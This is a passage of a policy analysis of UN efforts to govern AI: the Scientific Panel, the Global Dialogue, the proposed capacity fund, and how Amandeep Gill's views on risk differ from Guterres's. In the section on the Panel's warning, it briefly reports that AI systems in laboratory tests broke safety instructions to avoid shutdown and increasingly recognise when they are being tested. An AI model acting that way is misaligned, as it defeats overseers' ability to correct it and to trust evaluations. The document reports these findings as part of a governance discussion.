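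This is the clearest shift from risk towards development in the written record, and governments made it. They do not seem to have objected to the phrase "existential risk" itself, since the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is annexed, mentions rising catastrophic and existential risks in general. But they did not apply those words to AI. Developing countries are a large majority of the UN's members and had more use for computing power than for a research programme on alignment. The countries with the leading AI companies had little reason to want the UN to supervise AI safety.

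### The Scientific Panel and its warning

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and set the terms for the Global Dialogue, both promised in the Compact.

The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and do not recommend policy. They come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. Eight members are from Africa. A panel chosen only for expertise in frontier AI would have a very different membership, so the selection already reflects the Compact's emphasis on inclusion.

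The Panel nevertheless put catastrophic risk back into a UN document in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel said this could happen if novices used AI to do harm in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity, or if people lost control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising when someone was testing them, which makes the tests less informative.

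A stronger version of the warning spread more widely. Global Issues published *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) the day before the Dialogue opened. The quoted phrase comes from Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, who said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause such harm. This claim about the limits of knowledge is hard to dispute, but neither Bengio nor the Panel estimated how likely such a catastrophe is.

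The Panel stated that its report, including the warning, does not represent the views of the United Nations or of any government, and that no member has to endorse every point. Guterres welcomed the report at its launch, but what he called the "single lesson" he drew from it was different from the warning. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the lesson was that every delay in agreeing on common rules leaves governments and the public with less influence over where AI leads.

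The Panel also presented plenty of evidence for that reading. It cited estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model and depend on systems they cannot inspect.

### The Global Dialogue

The Panel presents its reports each year at the Global Dialogue, which governments scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to a United Nations statement. Companies, academics and civil society also take part. The Dialogue is a place to compare approaches and cannot impose rules, so IT for Change's complaint about the proposed forum applies to it too.

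Its main strength is attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). This cannot be literally true, since every member state could join the Compact negotiations. He presumably meant the summits and smaller groups where most earlier talks on AI took place. Attendance still matters because a government that had no part in writing a safety standard is less likely to apply it.

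### The capacity network and the fund

The development side of the programme consists of a fund and the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The network is further along than the fund. China is among the countries that have nominated centres for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The network mostly connects existing centres, so it can start without much new money.

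The Global Fund for AI needs a lot of new money. The Advisory Body meant it "to put a floor under the AI divide", and in the Compact governments asked Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for it. He responded with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers. These range from tier 0, where countries have weak electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy, to tier 4, where countries build their own large models.

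The fund would focus on moving countries from tier 0 to tier 1. A tier 1 country has some computing power in a university or ministry, a small group of specialists, and early projects in fields such as health or farming. Guterres argued that private investors would not pay for this because the returns are too low. He also doubted that other funds would fill the gap. An African summit had announced a $60 billion fund in 2025, but even if that money arrived and covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

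He proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to support a group of countries over two to four years. He did not say how many countries, but he expected most of them to come from three UN categories of vulnerable states, which together have 92 members. If 80 to 90 countries shared the full $3 billion equally, each would receive about $33 million to $38 million, or $8 million to $19 million a year. With $1 billion, each would receive $11 million to $13 million in total.

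Equal shares are a reasonable assumption, because Guterres expected the minimum capacity to cost about the same everywhere at first. A share of $35 million would be roughly half of Tuvalu's annual output, but less than 30 cents per person in Ethiopia, which has more than 120 million people. A server with eight leading AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so $35 million would buy perhaps a hundred of them and leave nothing for electricity or salaries.

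Guterres cited roughly $500 billion a year in private investment in AI infrastructure. The full $3 billion fund equals 0.6 per cent of one year's investment, but it would cover several years. Spread over two to four years, it would come to between 0.15 and 0.3 per cent annually. The comparison shows how little he is asking for, but it is a weaker guide to whether the money would be enough, since a tier 0 country needs only to adapt models that others have built, which is far cheaper than training a frontier model.

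Raising the money looks harder than spending it. He suggested that large technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. He cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But passengers pay that charge because governments such as France's require it, whereas technology companies could decline to donate. His other suggestions included bonds backed by donors' pledges, and cancelling poor countries' debts if they spent the savings on AI.

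The fund would do less for safety than for development. Guterres defined minimum capacity as skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation. This definition does not include the ability to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

By November 2026 the two aims had come closer together. In a brief on capacity-building published that month, the Scientific Panel argued for countries to test AI systems in their own languages, allAfrica reported. Models perform worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. Local testers could find failures that a laboratory in California would miss, and a fund could pay for their work. Guterres made a similar case in Barbados, where he included help for poorer countries in his proposed framework for managing AI risks.

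The fund has moved slowly. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations transcript. That is true only for companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, and there are very few of them. *Objective 5.9*, in the UN's online tracker for the Compact, marks the relevant milestone as "Completed", but the milestone was only to submit the report on financing options. In late November UN News still described the fund as something Guterres had proposed, and no government or company appears to have pledged any money to it.

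## What Amandeep Gill has said, 2023 to 2026

### Doubts about arms control, February 2023

Four months before Guterres spoke in favour of an AI agency, Gill doubted that arms control could be a model for governing AI. "Traditional arms control methods and approaches may not work in this space," he said in *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), a podcast from Carnegie Council, a New York ethics organisation.

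His main reason was that people use AI in many fields, each with its own regulators. He gave the example of software that helps doctors assess health risks, which can go on learning after a regulator has approved it, so its performance changes and nobody knows when it needs a new certificate. Companies and armies also keep their data and algorithms secret, and no international body does for military AI what the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. One of the hosts, Anja Kaspersen, who used to run the UN's disarmament work in Geneva, added that with AI, states can agree only on what they know how to verify, and Gill agreed.

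As chairman of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Gill got 125 countries to accept ten guiding principles but no binding rules. He defended the result by saying "you get what you can and then you build on top of that". He admitted that the only check on whether countries followed the principles was that some of them review their own new weapons.

Gill instead wanted regular meetings where governments and experts could tell each other about their failures. He gave the example of electronic locks that the United States developed to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He said someone decided to leak them to the other side because everyone would be safer.

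Gill also said his job was both to prevent the misuse of digital technology and to use it to speed up development. He said military and security questions were no longer part of his remit.

### The interviews of 2023

In May 2023 Gill argued that it was not too late to regulate AI and that the effort would test international cooperation, according to UN News' *‘Getting our act together’ on AI, and ensuring nobody’s left behind*. That summer, after Guterres had endorsed the idea of an agency, Gill told Fox News that governments were "way behind" in understanding AI and that rushed deployment concerned him most. His examples were decisions about prisoners and patients that relied on biased or incomplete data.

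In a September 2023 interview with the Associated Press, Gill said the UN could offer inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority that other groups could not (Peltz, 2023, *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*). He said it could bring in many more countries than the existing initiatives, and that it had a record of helping states promote peaceful uses of biological, chemical, nuclear and space technology and prevent their misuse. The UN could also tie promises about AI to human rights treaties. If an AI feature excluded a community, governments that had signed those treaties would already have a duty to act, which he said would create "a kind of compliance pressure".

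The argument from treaties is useful because it needs no new agreement. But it works better for discrimination than for catastrophic risks, because no human rights treaty covers how to test a frontier model. It is also weaker against the United States, the country with the most AI, which has never ratified several of the main treaties, including the one on economic and social rights.

Gill wanted to go beyond the "dichotomy of 'promise and peril'", which he thought came mostly from people who could already build and use AI. Countries without that capability have to ask how to get any of the benefits, and he wanted that question to be "front and center" too. He was probably right about where the dichotomy came from, but a frontier system that escaped human control could also harm countries that had never used it.

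When Peltz asked what kept him up at night, Gill said he feared that AI would delude people about what it could do and that it would concentrate technological and economic power in a few hands. He hoped it would not subvert democracy or "reduce our humaneness". He did not mention extinction or loss of control in the published excerpts, and he called himself "overall very optimistic about AI".

### Gill on an agency like the IAEA

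In the same interview he said the world needed a common understanding of what "agile, distributed model" would suit AI. A distributed model would presumably spread the work among several institutions, which is hard to reconcile with a single agency. The interview appeared a week after Guterres again raised the IAEA model at the General Assembly.

Gill does not appear to have publicly endorsed or rejected the agency. Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency* reported that the UN saw an urgent need for a watchdog but that member states would first have to agree on policies and interests. Those were the reporter's words, and Gill's quoted remarks were about urgency and the "governance gap". In July 2024 he told TIME that the traditional toolkit of arms control "falls short" for technologies like AI. In early 2026 he argued that the world was not ready for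 an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NDTV's *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*.

Gill's doubts about a treaty also count against a strong agency, even though an agency can exist without one. The IAEA operated for more than ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, but its inspections were narrow until the treaty gave it something broader to check.

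Other specialists had similar doubts. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) replied directly to Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI and nuclear technology were too different. Gill sat on the Advisory Body, so he presumably had some part in its decision not to recommend an agency for the time being.

Gill and Guterres disagree less than it seems, because Guterres had left the details of the agency open and shared Gill's doubts about fixed norms. Gill knew the details from his years in disarmament and kept explaining why the old tools would not suit AI.

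### Trust and the race to the bottom, 2024 and 2025

At Davos in January 2024, Gill called AI a test case for repairing trust with the Global South. GZERO Media's *AI is an opportunity to build trust with the Global South* reports his warning that leaving developing countries out would widen the existing mistrust and affect world politics. He thought AI's benefits would spread fairly only if governments and companies went beyond current business models, for example through public-private partnerships.

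Gill was more worried about rivalry that July, in TIME's interview *Amandeep Singh Gill*. He said the great powers had missed a chance to stop the nuclear arms race at disarmament talks in London in the mid-1950s, and took the danger seriously only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He wanted governments to form "habits of working together" on AI before a similar scare. This history gives only limited support to the idea of an AI agency, because governments founded the IAEA in those same years and the world's stock of warheads kept growing for almost three more decades.

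Gill saw a "narrow window" for cooperation because the General Assembly had just adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, one from the United States and one from China, with each country supporting the other's. He feared a "race to the bottom" without shared foundations. That consensus had ended by February 2026, when the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel (Cheney, 2026, *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*).

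He also told TIME that if commitments on AI are only voluntary, "the accountability gap increases". He wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules, with regular scientific assessments to keep governments' understanding up to date. When TIME asked how developing countries could benefit from AI, he put a say in its governance first and help with data, skills and computing power second. He did not want "someone deciding 'this is good for you. Please take it.'"

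Gill discussed the race to the bottom again in an Economic Times interview no later than April 2025. Telecomlive's *Global AI race should not create a risk to humanity* carries an extract in which he warned competitors against overlooking governance or risks to humanity, but did not specify the risks. In another 2025 interview, *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill* on the German development ministry site BMZ Digital, he said that trade-offs between access and safety, and between present and future harms, "remain contentious". He did not say which he would choose.

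### India's AI Impact Summit, February 2026

India held the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began with a British summit on safety in 2023. Gill told NDTV beforehand that "the aperture has widened from extreme risk to impact", and to the capacities that countries needed to achieve it. He approved of the change. The wider agenda still includes extreme risk, but attendees have to divide their time between it and everything else.

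Much of what Gill said in India was about jobs. He said software companies were already saving 20 to 40 per cent of the human work in coding, and that call centres and other outsourcing firms were next. This complicates the usual case for access, because India had done well from earlier digital technology by selling services to richer countries, and AI could take that business away however many Indians had access to it.

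On 16 February, the summit's first day, Gill lectured in New Delhi on AI and international cooperation. ThePrint's *AI both ‘idiot’ and ‘savant’, can replace human experts with virtual workers* (2026) reports that he called AI an "idiot savant". He said it relied on "statistical tricks, not real understanding", and could mistake a blurred background for an animal. He also said that AI systems which had worked alone for ten minutes a year earlier now worked for hours, and would soon manage days or weeks. His concerns included inscrutable behaviour by models and superintelligent AI. His point about longer unsupervised work matters more for safety than his point about understanding, because a system left to work for several days can do damage whether or not it understands anything.

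He then turned to the AI divide, saying that all of Africa had had fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, while one mid-level Chinese university had 1,200 and Meta had 600,000. In a later speech he made a narrower claim, that African researchers and developers had fewer than 1,000 GPUs available for training models on local languages. This is easier to believe, since ordinary gaming computers also contain GPUs.

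He used these figures to argue for Guterres's proposed fund, which he said would cost less than 1 per cent of what a single country had spent on AI infrastructure the year before. He also argued from history that the countries that gain most from a technology are those that spread it through their economies, not necessarily those that invent it. His example, England's use of a French steam engine, is shaky because the first practical steam engines were English, but his argument does not depend on it.

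A week later, he told Cheney that developing countries felt they had missed three industrial revolutions. "We don't want to miss this one", he said. He said governance could be an "accelerator of opportunities" as well as a way to limit risk, since a scientific panel could identify where AI would do the most good and warn of job losses.

### "Relatively minor", May 2026

On 15 May Gill gave the opening address, by video, at a Seattle University conference on ethics and technology. According to GeekWire (2026), he called AI a "relatively minor risk" for now but said it could become a "systemic risk". He said it might soon get past cybersecurity defences, speed up wars and make it impossible to agree on facts. He was especially worried that AI would lower the threshold for conflict and set countries on "escalation ladders that we cannot control".

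Gill cited the world's reaction to Claude Mythos as a reason to govern AI internationally. Anthropic, the model's developer, had kept it from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. But he also called AI governance a "sovereign decision" and said the UN would not tell countries how to regulate. These positions are compatible if international governance means sharing knowledge and common approaches, but harder to reconcile if it means stopping one country's model from damaging another's networks.

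Gill did not say what he was comparing AI with when he used the word "minor", and he did say that the danger could grow soon. Even so, the word looked like an understatement only two months later, after the attack on Hugging Face and the Scientific Panel's warning.

### Since July 2026

In September 2026, while Guterres was calling runaway AI an existential threat, Gill's UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies was preparing a conference in New York on "AI from the ground up". The office's programme, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, scheduled it for the 21st, two days before the Security Council met on loss of control of AI. The conference's main product was a method for helping governments write costed national AI strategies. Lesotho was the first country to use it and had to work out how to get computing power despite being short of energy and water.

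In Moscow on 12 October, Gill discussed whether AI could destroy humanity. The headline of his interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* (2026), quotes him as saying that he does not think AI can do so by itself. He named inequality and the loss of cultural diversity as risks. Kommersant reported that he also said states could rely on existing international norms and humanitarian law, including in military matters, and that lethal weapons using AI needed human control.

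The qualification "by itself" leaves open the possibility that people could cause a catastrophe with AI, or put it in charge of something it should not control. Gill's message was still more reassuring than the one Guterres had given four weeks earlier. Gill does not appear to have taken a public position on the slowdown that AI companies were debating at the time, or on Guterres's point that nobody could verify a voluntary pause.

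### How far Gill differs from Guterres

Guterres and Gill agree on most of the programme. Both want the fund, the Scientific Panel and a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and both accept that member states must decide. Guterres has also taken up Gill's favourite theme, telling the General Assembly in September 2026 that the new power of AI was "highly-concentrated". He argued that the central threat was a lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself, as Moyo reported. Gill said something similar in Moscow.

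Some of the remaining difference comes from their jobs and audiences. Guterres speaks to the Security Council about threats to peace, while Gill has to help governments that may have only a handful of AI specialists. Gill's message about existing law and national choice suited Moscow, since Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. But Gill did not devise it for that audience. Eight months earlier, he had told NDTV in Delhi that his worry was "not about robots taking over humanity" but about people losing touch with each other and with real problems.

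Gill and Guterres do seem to differ in substance on two points. Gill thinks an AI takeover is less likely, or at least less worth worrying about, than Guterres has recently implied. Guterres now asks for independent evaluation and oversight of frontier systems, while Gill talks mostly about countries learning from each other. As an under-secretary-general, Gill can hardly campaign against Guterres's policy, so what he chooses to stress is probably the best available clue to his own opinion, though not a very strong one.

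### Does he underrate frontier risk?

The case against Gill's emphasis is that the gravest dangers come from a few companies and could arrive faster than the UN can act. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September that AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and that he asked for frontier AI to be licensed. Licensing would require developers to satisfy a regulator, which is much stricter than anything Gill has proposed. Gill's own story about nuclear locks also supports this case, because that exchange needed only two rival governments, not a universal forum.

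Gill has conceded that the UN is slow, but he argued on the Carnegie Council podcast that the slowness is worth accepting because small groups of like-minded countries leave others behind. Rules written without those other countries would lack information about how AI fails in local use. They would also lack those countries' consent, which matters once a company moves a data centre to one of them or a copied model turns up there.

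This is a good answer for AI that is already in use around the world. It is weaker for the next frontier model, which only a few governments can stop, and including everyone else has not won over the most important of them, the United States. Gill's argument is about who should help make the rules, and it doesn't justify leaving frontier testing off the agenda or calling the risk minor. The developing countries he speaks for would have little protection if he were wrong.
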